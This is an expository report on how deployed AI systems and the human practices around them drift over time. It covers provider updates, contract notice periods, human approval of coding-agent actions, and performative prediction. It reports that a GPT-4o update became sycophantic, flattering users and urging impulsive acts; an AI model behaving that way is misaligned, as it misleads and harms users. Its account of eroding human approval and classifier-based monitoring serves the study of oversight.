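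*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) studies changes in a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice and varied the share of it that was subtly harmful. One of the models reasons step by step before it answers, and its behavior was indistinguishable from that of a copy trained only on correct advice until three-quarters of the advice was harmful. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. The experiment shows how a model could pass a buyer's tests with one reasoning setting and then give worse answers when someone shortens the reasoning to save money. Kaplan caused this drift deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that providers' updates also cause it.

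Kaplan also describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name. The balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations reversed between the two tests. The provider can point that name at updated versions, so the reversal may well be product drift.

In the best-known early study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and found large differences between the two dates in mathematics, code and answers to sensitive questions. Chauvin and colleagues object that the March and June models were explicitly different versions. The study is evidence of how much a model's successor can differ after three months, which matters to anyone who uses an alias, but it isn't evidence that a fixed snapshot drifts. The models it tested are also now several generations old.

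### Two accounts from providers

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had concluded that this behavior was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

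OpenAI had made several training changes at once, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update had gone through the normal checks. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI put more weight on the positive results. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce it in advance. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT since May 2024.

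The April update was product drift, because OpenAI released a newly trained model under an existing name. Sunday night's system prompt change was version drift, and the rollback was product drift again. A firm whose staff used ChatGPT that week could have seen at least three kinds of behavior under one name without changing anything itself.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes a decline in Claude models between August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs that "intermittently degraded" responses. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists the effects: some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose poorer responses more often than it should have. Willison (2025) quotes the company's denial that it ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or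 server load. If Anthropic's account is right, the episode was unintended version drift.

The bugs were hard to recognize. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the complaints at first looked like normal variation, and that Anthropic was running Claude on three hardware platforms. Exposure to the routing bug also varied widely. According to Anthropic's figures, quoted in a forum discussion of *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a routine change on 29 August increased the misrouting, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. On Google's Vertex AI service, it affected less than 0.0004% of requests over about three weeks. Although this compares a peak with an average, customers of the two services clearly had different experiences.

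A similar fault in the invented claims office would be easy to miss. Suppose 16% of a month's 10,000 claims go to badly configured servers, where the model gets 15% wrong instead of 5%. Total errors rise from 500 to 660. If the office tests the model every day on 100 claims with known answers, the expected number of errors per test rises only from 5 to 6.6. Chance alone moves that count by about 2 on a typical day, so one day's test would not reveal the fault. Thirty days of tests would make it obvious, with about 198 errors instead of 150, but by then the fault would have affected a month of real decisions.

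Repairs also reached customers at different times. According to FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues*, Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, but the fix reached Vertex AI on 16 September and Amazon's Bedrock on 18 September. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the problem as resolved on 17 September. If FAUN.dev's dates are right, that was a day before the fix reached Bedrock.

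### Notice periods and contracts

Facchini also examined what providers promise about such changes by coding 43 passages from six firms' public documents as they stood on 29 October 2026. The table covers the firms that served the models in the audits.

| Firm | Minimum notice stated for regular models | Notice or status for a model in the audits | What the contract allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14: 3 months | OpenAI may update its services; the customer may leave if they become materially worse |
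| Google | None for stable versions | gemini-2.0-flash: 3.5 months | Google may discontinue any API at any time |
| Mistral | 6 months | mistral-large-2411: 3 months | Mistral must give reasonable notice before discontinuing a service, with no number of days |
| Together AI (host for DeepSeek) | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirects | DeepSeek-V3.1: only a removal date published | No guarantee of stability without a separate order form |
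| Anthropic | 60 days | claude-fable-5-1: still in service | Anthropic may end the contract on 30 days' notice |

Facchini could compare the promised notice with the notice given only for OpenAI and Mistral, and both gave half of what they had promised. OpenAI's policy permits a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. The promised periods are easy to change because they appear in documentation that the firm can edit. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same or that the provider will announce changes to it. Facchini coded the passages alone, with help from a language model. Large customers may have negotiated better terms.

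Notice periods mainly cover a model's retirement, which is product drift. Buyers get less protection against version drift. Four of the firms offer fixed snapshots, and Facchini judges Anthropic's promise the strongest. Even that promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings, any of which can change the model's answers. Release notes help only a little. Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of nine providers publish them, but fewer than half document changes in how existing versions behave.

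Independent tests could fill some of this gap, but six of the nine providers have terms that may discourage them. Cohere's terms forbid using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five restrict use for competing products, and those restrictions could plausibly extend to benchmarking. A model change can also create legal duties, but Facchini reads the EU's AI Act as setting no notice period for a model on which another company has built a high-risk system.

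Facchini advises buyers to use a fixed version where one exists, to record which model answered each request, and to treat any notice of retirement or redirection as a reason for a new audit. A buyer given three months' notice has only that long to choose a successor, test it, adjust its instructions and teach staff where the new model goes wrong.

### When a more accurate model makes the team less accurate

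A buyer may need to prepare carefully even for an update that makes fewer mistakes. The update may introduce errors where people have learned to trust the old model, as Bansal and colleagues explain in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019).

The researchers tested this with CAJA, a platform on which people and a simulated AI system play an abstract game together. Nobody has played the game before, so results depend less on differences in skill and more on what players learn about their AI partner. In these experiments, an update that made the AI more accurate could still lower the joint performance of the person and the AI. The artificial setting helps isolate the mechanism, but it can't show how large the effect would be among experienced staff who have months to adapt.

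In the invented claims office, the model makes 300 errors among 2,000 complicated claims and 200 among 8,000 simple ones. Suppose staff have learned to concentrate on the complicated claims, where they catch 280 of the 300 errors. On simple claims they catch 120 of the 200. They catch the usual 400 errors in total, and 100 wrong letters reach customers.

Now the provider improves the model, and the total falls from 500 errors to 400. Staff go on checking as before, so they still catch about 93% of the errors on complicated claims and 60% of those on simple claims. The result depends on where the remaining errors are:

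| | Errors on complicated claims | Errors on simple claims | Errors caught | Wrong letters sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 300 | 200 | 400 | 100 |
| Update A | 100 | 300 | 273 | 127 |
| Update B | 200 | 200 | 307 | 93 |

Both updates raise the model's accuracy from 95% to 96%. Update B only removes errors on complicated claims, so fewer wrong letters go out. Update A removes more of those errors but adds 100 on simple claims, which staff barely check, and 27 more customers receive a wrong letter each month. With update A, staff catch 68% of all errors instead of 80%, although every clerk works as before. A manager who looks only at the number of corrections would see it drop by about a third and might conclude that the update had succeeded.

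Bansal and colleagues also propose a way to train updates that are more like B. Ordinary training minimizes a loss, a number that grows as the model makes more or worse mistakes. Their method adds an extra penalty for mistakes on cases that the old model got right:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ · (loss on cases the old model got right).

A larger λ gives more weight to compatibility with the old model, possibly reducing accuracy. On three datasets, the method produced more compatible updates that were still highly accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the method to individual users, since a new mistake matters most to the people who encounter that kind of case. The improvement in the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy ranged from about 4% for one group of records to about 60% for another. This follow-up studies the training method and does not replicate the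 experiment with people.

A company that trains its own model can choose λ and knows something about its users' habits. A rented model may serve thousands of organizations whose staff have learned to check different things, and the provider sees none of that checking. An update could therefore act like A in one office and like B in another. The buyer can still save a set of its own cases, with the correct answers and the old model's answers, and run the new model on them before switching. The cases to show staff are those that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. The buyer has to collect the old model's answers before the provider retires it.

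## When procedures change around an unchanged model

Suppose that customers, policies and law stay the same for a year, and that the provider leaves its model alone. P(X, Y) and f are then both fixed, and the model in the invented claims office goes on making 500 errors in every 10,000 decisions. But the letter a customer receives isn't f(x) itself. It is

decision = h(x, f(x)),

where h stands for everything staff do between the model's answer and the letter: whether anyone opens the file, what that person looks for, and when the rules allow a reversal. A test of the model measures only f, and h can change on a Monday morning because two clerks are off sick.

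### The share of outputs that people check

Staff may stop checking some outputs. An office with a backlog might exempt claims under 200 euros from checks for a month and then never end the exemption. Every error on a small claim would then reach the customer, however carefully the clerks checked the larger ones.

Anthropic has measured a change of this kind among users of Claude Code, its coding agent, which uses a language model to write code, edit files and run commands on the user's computer. Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each action by default, but users could switch to full auto-approval. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval about 20% of the time, while those who had reached 750 sessions chose it over 40% of the time.

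Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they shift towards letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. The reasons for the interruptions support this only in part. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and in 32% the user was correcting the agent or supplying technical context it lacked. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already got enough help. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. The study doesn't measure how many of the agent's errors each group caught, so it can't show whether experienced users caught a larger or smaller share.

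It also cannot establish that habit alone explains the rise in auto-approval. Anthropic released new models while the data were being collected, so users may have approved more in later sessions because the agent had improved. The data cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Users that heavy may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start. Because manual approval was the default, some of the rise may also come from people finding a setting they had wanted all along.

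Anthropic has an argument that separates the effect of habit from that of model releases, but it concerns the length of turns rather than approvals. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. Anthropic reasons that if better models were the whole cause, turn length should have jumped at each release, but it rose smoothly. That is decent evidence that something besides the model was changing, possibly users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks, or improvements to the rest of the product. But the argument rests on one turn in a thousand, and the median turn stayed at roughly 45 seconds throughout. Comparing new and experienced users on the same day, with the same model, would test habit more directly, but Anthropic has not published that comparison.

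### The effort behind each check

People can also keep checking every output but check each one less carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most commands are harmless. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, so they evidently don't approve everything automatically.

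The same article describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission request on screen. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who met the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

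A model release can't explain a decline within a single session, so this experiment is cleaner evidence about human effort than the auto-approval figures. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% describe different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Anthropic published the experiment to justify replacing human approval with an automatic check, so it had an interest in humans scoring poorly.

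A person answered every request in that experiment, as the procedure required, so an auditor checking only for missing approvals would have found none.

### Cut-offs and override rules

In the invented hospital, a cut-off of 1.645 flags 50 of the 1,000 patients scored each day. If a ward manager raises it to 1.88 to reduce a tired team's workload, the model flags 30. Its AUROC and calibration stay the same because the scores haven't changed. But if 4 of the 20 patients between the two cut-offs have the infection, the hospital loses 4 useful alerts a day.

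An override rule determines who may depart from the model's output and how much effort that takes. Kentucky courts use a pretrial risk score, which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be rearrested if released before trial. Between 2011 and 2013, the recommendations accompanying the scores changed while the predictions stayed the same. The new recommendations themselves affected judges' bail decisions.

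Users of Claude Code write their own override rules. An *allow-rule* stops the program from asking permission for a certain kind of command. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created one for shell commands, which give direct instructions to the operating system. It also reports that 5% had allowed every shell command and another 43% had allowed programs such as Python, which is nearly as broad because Python can run almost anything. The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A developer can write such a rule in a few seconds to stop an annoying question, and the rule stays in force after the developer has forgotten it.

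A provider can also change the rule. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making *auto mode* the default for new sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, a separate program called a classifier reviews each action in the user's place and sorts it as safe or risky. A small firm whose staff had never opened the settings got a new checking procedure while its coding model stayed the same.

The new procedure may well be better. When Anthropic gave the classifier the dangerous commands from its experiment, it blocked 89% of them. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved and let through only 6 that they had refused. Practice can therefore become safer as it moves away from what an organization originally judged safe. But if a firm accepted the agent because a person approved every command, that reason no longer holds, and somebody has to judge the new arrangement on its own evidence.

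### New purposes and unknown users

A model's answers can also stay the same while people start using them to settle a different question. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) describes this at an English social welfare organization that was introducing a model into a programme to prevent falls among older adults. The fieldwork ran from December 2022 to May 2023 and included over 100 hours of observation and 53 interviews.

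The software reported *feature importance*, a measure of how much each input contributes to the predictions. Staff at the organization tried to use these figures to anticipate which care services the model's results would call for, but found that carers couldn't act on the features. Age, for example, can predict falls very well, but no service can lower it. A more accurate model wouldn't have helped, because it would still have predicted who was likely to fall, while the staff wanted to know how to prevent falls.

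In that case the project team could at least see what people were doing with the output. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) uses the term *undeclared consumers* for users of a model's output whom the model's builders don't know about. These users may work without the checks that make the output safe for its original purpose.

Suppose the model in the invented claims office refuses 1,000 of the 10,000 claims each month, 200 of them wrongly, and wrongly approves another 300. Staff catch 80% of both kinds of error, turning 160 wrong refusals into payments and 240 wrong approvals into refusals. Customers therefore receive 1,080 refusals, of which 40, a little under 4%, are wrong. Now the fraud department finds the table in which the software stores the model's answers and starts using the refusals as a list of suspects. The table holds the answers from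 before staff checked them, so 200 of the 1,000 people on the list, or 20%, have a valid claim.

Neither department has made a mistake by its own standards. The claims manager knows that fewer than 4% of refusals are wrong, and may have told the fraud department so. The error rate for the new purpose is about five times as high, though the model and the clerks are working as before.

The claims manager might later ask to lower the refusal threshold because clerks can reverse wrong refusals quickly. Customers would get much the same letters, but more innocent people would appear on the fraud department's list of suspects. Nobody would think to warn the investigators, because nobody in claims knows that they use the table.

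### Staff and training

The people who carry out a procedure affect how it works, even when the written version stays the same. Pentland, Vaast and Wolf (2021), in *Theorizing Process Dynamics with Directed Graphs*, studied four dermatology clinics that shared one electronic records system. Record-keeping was less complex where nurses were responsible for entering the data than where residents (doctors in specialist training) or scribes were. The study did not examine a machine-learning model, and it compared clinics with each other rather than over time. Still, it suggests that a clinic could change how it uses software just by giving the job to someone else.

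Training matters most when the model and the user disagree. Reinmund and colleagues, who reviewed 22 long-running studies of machine-learning tools in care, cite radiologists who, because the interface gave them too little information, struggled with predictions that contradicted their own judgment. People in this position tend to rely on the tool less or learn about it informally as they go.

Informal knowledge is lost when the people who have it leave. In the claims office, the longest-serving clerks might know that the model misreads policies with a handwritten amendment, although the manual doesn't mention it. If three of them retire, their replacements can follow the manual exactly and still miss errors that the old team would have caught. The clerks who stay may also lose some of their skill from working with the model.

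Turnover can change average practice even when no individual changes a habit. The longest turns in Claude Code became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026. Anthropic suggests that one reason may be a larger and more varied user population, which doubled between January and mid-February. If new users auto-approve 20% of their sessions and experienced users 40%, a team of experienced users that doubles in size by hiring beginners will auto-approve 30% of its sessions, assuming that everyone runs the same number. A manager might mistake the drop from 40% for growing caution.

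### Drift toward less reliance

Some of the best evidence of drift in the courts shows judges coming to rely less on risk scores, although many writers on automation worry that people will trust it too much. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to a risk score, criticizes many researchers for assuming "with no empirical basis" that judges, police officers and government workers tend to rely on such tools uncritically.

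In 2011 Kentucky made its pretrial risk score a mandatory part of every bail decision. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) analysed more than one million criminal cases from the state and found that the law significantly changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of people released before trial. Both changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. A Kentucky policy researcher told the outlet that judges were overriding the tool's findings.

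Kentucky replaced its scoring instrument in 2013, so it is an imperfect example of drift around an unchanged model. Judges might have given the new instrument's scores less weight than the old one's. Still, the rules required judges to consider a score throughout the period, and their decisions moved back toward what they had been before the law.

It is hard to say whether the fading did harm. Stevenson found that missed court dates and crime before trial increased along with releases. Judges who returned to their old habits may therefore have prevented some crimes while keeping some harmless people in jail. A falling rate of agreement with a model is not enough to tell whether people are rejecting good advice or bad.

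Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compare Kentucky with Virginia, where judges received a risk score when sentencing offenders. The tools clearly recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants in both states, but the reforms had little or no effect on incarceration rates. They conclude that the effects of these tools "depend crucially on how judges use them". Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* that the way courts have introduced pretrial tools has limited what the tools could achieve. A small overall effect isn't evidence of drift, because judges could have disregarded the scores from the first day. The case for drift in Kentucky depends on the early effect and its later decline.

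The people who pass a model's output along can also reduce its influence. Waardenburg and colleagues (2022) studied staff in the Dutch police whose job was to pass a crime-prediction model's output to officers. Over time, the staff began filtering the predictions and eventually replaced them with their own judgment. An officer could have believed that the model was guiding the patrols when the staff's judgment was guiding them instead.

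People often have good reasons to rely on a model less. Reinmund and colleagues describe care workers who noticed that a tool did not account for things they could see, such as a patient's appearance. In child welfare, case workers may want to know whether a child is in danger this week, but the model predicts whether somebody will refer the family again in the long run. Sometimes people use a model less for reasons unrelated to distrust. At one site, doctors rarely received the medical histories that a tool had generated, because overworked nurses had no time to print and deliver them.

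Relying too little on the model also causes errors. If the claims office's clerks lose confidence in it and wrongly reverse 3% of its 9,500 correct decisions, they create 285 new errors. Even if they still catch 400 of the model's 500 errors, 385 wrong letters go out instead of 100. The correction rate rises from 4% to nearly 7%. A manager who assumes that every correction fixes a mistake will conclude that the model has got much worse, and may replace it.

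### Small changes and sudden complexity

Each of these changes can be minor, and an organization may expect their combined effect to be minor too. In *The Dynamics of Drift in Digitized Processes*, Pentland, Liu and colleagues (2020) used a simulation to explore when that expectation fails. They represented a process as a network in which each node is a step, such as opening a claim or approving a payment, and an arrow (an edge) from one step to another means that the second sometimes directly follows the first. The simulation then added and removed edges incrementally.

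The network could drift in this way into a state that physicists call *self-organized criticality*. The standard illustration is a pile of sand that grows one grain at a time. The slope steepens until it is only just stable, after which the next grain may do nothing or may start an avalanche. Adding grains is enough to bring the pile to this state, without anyone steering it. In the simulated process, further small changes near the critical state could set off a burst in which complexity rose sharply and the structure of the process changed.

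A simple calculation, separate from the simulation, helps explain how a few extra edges can matter so much. If handling a claim takes five stages and there is one way to do each, the process has one route. If staff find a second way to do each stage, it has 2⁵ = 32 routes. With ten stages, it has 1,024. The number of edges grows steadily, but the number of routes doubles each time a stage gains an alternative, so testing every route soon becomes impossible.

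A process can have many routes without drifting. Pentland, Vaast and Wolf mention an invoice-approval process with over 1,000 pathways, and point out that a network that never changes can produce thousands. They use "change" only when steps or edges appear or disappear, or when some edges become more common.

In the simulation, systems with adaptive programming were prone to the bursts, and systems with deterministic programming were not. Roughly, adaptive software adjusts its behavior based on past use, while deterministic software follows fixed rules. A frozen model that always sends its answers to the same queue is closer to the deterministic kind. If the claims office added a tool that learned to route each claim to whichever clerk had approved similar ones fastest, the process as a whole would become more adaptive, even though the model that decides the claims was still frozen.

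Pentland, Liu and colleagues offer these simulation results as propositions for others to test. The results show that gradual drift can end in an abrupt change under the simulation's assumptions. They don't establish that this has happened in any real office, or how an office could tell that such a change was close.

### Measuring practice from system logs

To test such propositions, researchers need a record of how work changes from day to day. Many organizations have one because their software logs each action with the time and the role of the person who took it. Pentland, Vaast and Wolf obtained the four dermatology clinics' logs for 2016 and 2017, with more than 7.5 million entries from over 57,000 patient visits.

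They used 300 types of event, such as checking in a patient or opening the list of medicines. For each clinic and each day, they counted how often each event occurred and how often each event directly followed each other one. The second count gives a list of 12,421 numbers, one for every pair of events that ever occurred in sequence. To compare two days with lists a and b, they calculated the *cosine similarity*:

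similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² · √Σ bᵢ²).

The result is 1 if the two days have the same mix of sequences and approaches 0 as the mixes diverge. A busy day and a quiet day can score 1, because only the proportions matter.

The work hardly changed for months at a time, but it shifted abruptly in all four clinics simultaneously on 7 June 2016, 1 September 2016, 15 April 2017 and 1 September 2017. The medical staff had not noticed the shifts and could not explain them, and the technicians who maintained the system confirmed that no upgrade or retrieval error had caused them.

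The change on 7 June came from a privacy control that the hospital added to psychiatric records that day. Dermatologists don't normally open those records, so they never saw the control, but it left entries in the log of every visit. The other three dates were the start or end of flu season, when staff ask every patient about vaccination. The pattern returned to its earlier form when flu season ended in April 2017, but the change from the privacy control appeared to be permanent.

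The study thus shows that logs can be used to detect changes in work that the people doing it haven't noticed. Because the main changes were sudden and didn't involve a model, it doesn't show that the same method would detect slow drift in how people check a model. The method could be adapted for that purpose, but the choice of comparison would matter. Pentland, Vaast and Wolf compared each day with a fixed reference day, and each five-day period with the five days before it.

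Suppose that in January the claims office's clerks open the attachments in 90 of every 100 claims and approve the other 10 without opening them. The number approved without opening the attachments then rises by 8 each month, reaching 50 in June. The log would record three sequences: from claim to attachment, from attachment to approval, and from claim straight to approval. Per 100 claims, the counts in that order are (90, 90, 10) in January and (50, 50, 50) in June.

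| Comparison | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| January with February | 0.997 |
| May with June | 0.990 |
| January with June | 0.859 |

An office that compares each month only with the previous one would see a similarity of about 0.99 or more every time. It would need to keep January's figures to see how much practice had changed since then.

Even then, the log can't distinguish a clerk who reads an attachment from one who only opens it. The time between opening a file and approving the claim gives a hint, but a fast approval may come from an expert or from somebody who has stopped reading. Pentland, Vaast and Wolf could date the shifts in their data from the log, but to explain them they had to talk to medical and technical staff, who helped them rule out explanations such as turnover or a different mix of patients.

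## How staff practice and model behaviour change each other

A model and the habits of the staff who use it rarely change independently. Staff produce much of the model's input data, and their actions affect the outcomes it predicts. Their decisions can become training examples for its next version, and regular use of the model can affect how well they work without it. Researchers have measured some of these effects in hospitals, while the evidence for others comes from simulations or theory.

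### Traces of staff judgment in the inputs

Some of a model's input records what staff have already noticed. When a doctor suspects an infection and orders a blood culture, the order goes into the patient's record, and it may raise the risk score from a model that uses the record. Such a model can look accurate while adding little to what the doctor already knows.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked for this effect in the first version of Epic's sepsis model. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. The model had scored each patient every 20 minutes, and the researchers counted only each patient's highest score in a given period. They then shortened the period to exclude scores recorded after staff had acted.

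| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores from before staff ordered a relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model ranked patients no better than chance before staff had ordered any blood cultures, lactate tests, antibiotics or intravenous fluids. In 85% of the sepsis cases, the first of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria, so even a test that uses only predictions made before that point credits the model for much of what the doctors already suspected.

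Part of the drop occurs simply because an earlier cut-off leaves less information about each patient. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If the earlier cut-off hurt both models equally, it explains about 0.09 of the 0.15 that Epic's model lost between the second and third rows. The remaining 0.06 would come from that model's reliance on orders. This split is rough, partly because nursing scores can also reflect what staff suspect.

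The study covered one hospital and did not track changes in ordering habits. It is good evidence that clinicians' behavior was part of the model's input, but it doesn't show that a change in behavior made the model drift. That is still a natural inference, because if doctors started waiting for an alert before ordering a blood culture, the model would lose one of the signals that used to trigger the alert.

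A later study of the same version also suggests that its alerts gave staff little warning. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023 and found a median lead time of 0 minutes, so at least half of the alerts came no earlier than the onset of sepsis.

A provider can reduce this dependence. Epic released a second version in 2022, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for scores given before the onset of sepsis. When the researchers counted only scores given before the first relevant order, it fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. They defined sepsis differently from Kamran's team, so the figures are not directly comparable.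 But they also ran the old version silently alongside the new one, which did better by both measures. More than 100 organizations were still using the old version in August 2025.

The new version's good results depend partly on whether researchers evaluate it per patient or per score. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) obtained an AUROC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but only 0.62 when they evaluated every score separately.

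Staff also affect a model's inputs by how they measure and record data. In the studies that Reinmund and colleagues reviewed, one hospital changed the sensitivity of its troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, while introducing a model that warns of deteriorating patients. The change put one of the model's inputs on a different scale. Elsewhere, staff photographed patients' eyes in rooms that were too bright, which lowered the quality of the images for a model that screens for diabetic eye disease. Using a model can also lead staff to make such changes. One tool required care workers to collect and enter a lot of extra data, and Reinmund and colleagues note that such extra work encourages workarounds.

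The invented claims office shows how a shortcut can affect a model. The policy doesn't cover 1,100 of the 10,000 monthly claims (the 800 that the model rightly refuses and the 300 that it wrongly approves). Suppose the staff who open the mail mark a claim "query" if something looks odd, and the model uses the mark. They mark 1,000 claims, of which 600 are not covered. Of the 9,000 unmarked claims, 500 (5.6%) are not covered.

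As staff get used to the model, they start marking only half as many claims of each kind. They used to leave a claim unmarked after checking it and finding nothing odd, but now they often don't check it at all. A marked claim still has a 60% chance of not being covered, but 800 of the 9,500 unmarked claims (8.4%) are now not covered. Both P(X) and P(Y|X) have changed, although the customers and policies are the same.

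### Predictions that change outcomes

A hospital predicts infections so that staff can try to prevent some of them. In the invented hospital, the model flags 50 patients a day, and 15 of them (30%) would develop the infection without early treatment. If nurses act on the alerts and prevent 10 of those 15 infections, only 5 of the 50 flagged patients (10%) become infected, and the hospital's records make the model appear to overstate the risk threefold.

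Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, argue that the more effective a model and the resulting treatment are, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They also warn that refitting the model may not be the best response. If the invented hospital retrains on its new records, the model will learn that such patients have a 10% risk. Some of them will then fall below the cut-off, nurses will no longer treat them early, and infections will return. Lenert and colleagues explain what to expect when a model works well, but they do not measure how often it happens.

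In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give a general mathematical account of predictions that influence their own targets. They write θ for the model's parameters (its weights) and D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that arises when people act on that model. A different model would lead people to act differently and so produce different data. Retraining is a repeated step:

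θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ).

Here Z is a case with its outcome, and ℓ is the loss on that case. The organization collects data while model θₜ is in use and picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on those data. It then deploys the new model, which changes the data again. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data collected while it is in use gives back the same model.

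Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 15% of a group of borrowers would default anyway, and that each percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.4 points to the default rate through higher interest. If the bank predicts 15%, then 21% default. It retrains its model and predicts 21%, and 23.4% default. With further retraining, the default rate rises to about 24.4% and then approaches 25%, where the prediction matches the result.

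At that point the model is perfectly calibrated, but 10 of the 25 percentage points come from the bank's own interest rates. Retraining has therefore settled on a self-fulfilling prediction, which can be accurate and still do harm. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) examine this problem in medicine in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

Retraining doesn't always settle. The main theorem uses a sensitivity ε, which limits how far the data can move when the model changes:

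W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖.

W₁ is the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The slope of the loss changes at a rate of at most β, and its curvature is at least γ. If ε is smaller than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to it by εβ/γ or less. In the bank example with squared error, β equals γ and ε is 0.4, so the gap to 25% shrinks from 10 points to 4, then to 1.6 and 0.64.

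Without these conditions, retraining can alternate between opposite predictions forever. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half, and 1 if it is lower. Suppose every patient falls ill without a treatment that always works, and a hospital gives it only to patients with a predicted risk of at least 50%. If the model predicts illness, everyone gets the treatment and stays well. The retrained model then predicts health, so nobody gets the treatment and everyone falls ill, and the next model predicts illness again.

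The theorem assumes that D(θ) is fixed, so that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. Practice drift breaks this assumption. In the bank example, the figure of 0.4 depends on how strongly loan officers let the prediction influence the interest rate. If they come to rely on it more and the figure rises to 0.6, the stable default rate rises from 25% to 37.5%. The data then drift, and so does the model, because each retraining moves it closer to the new rate.

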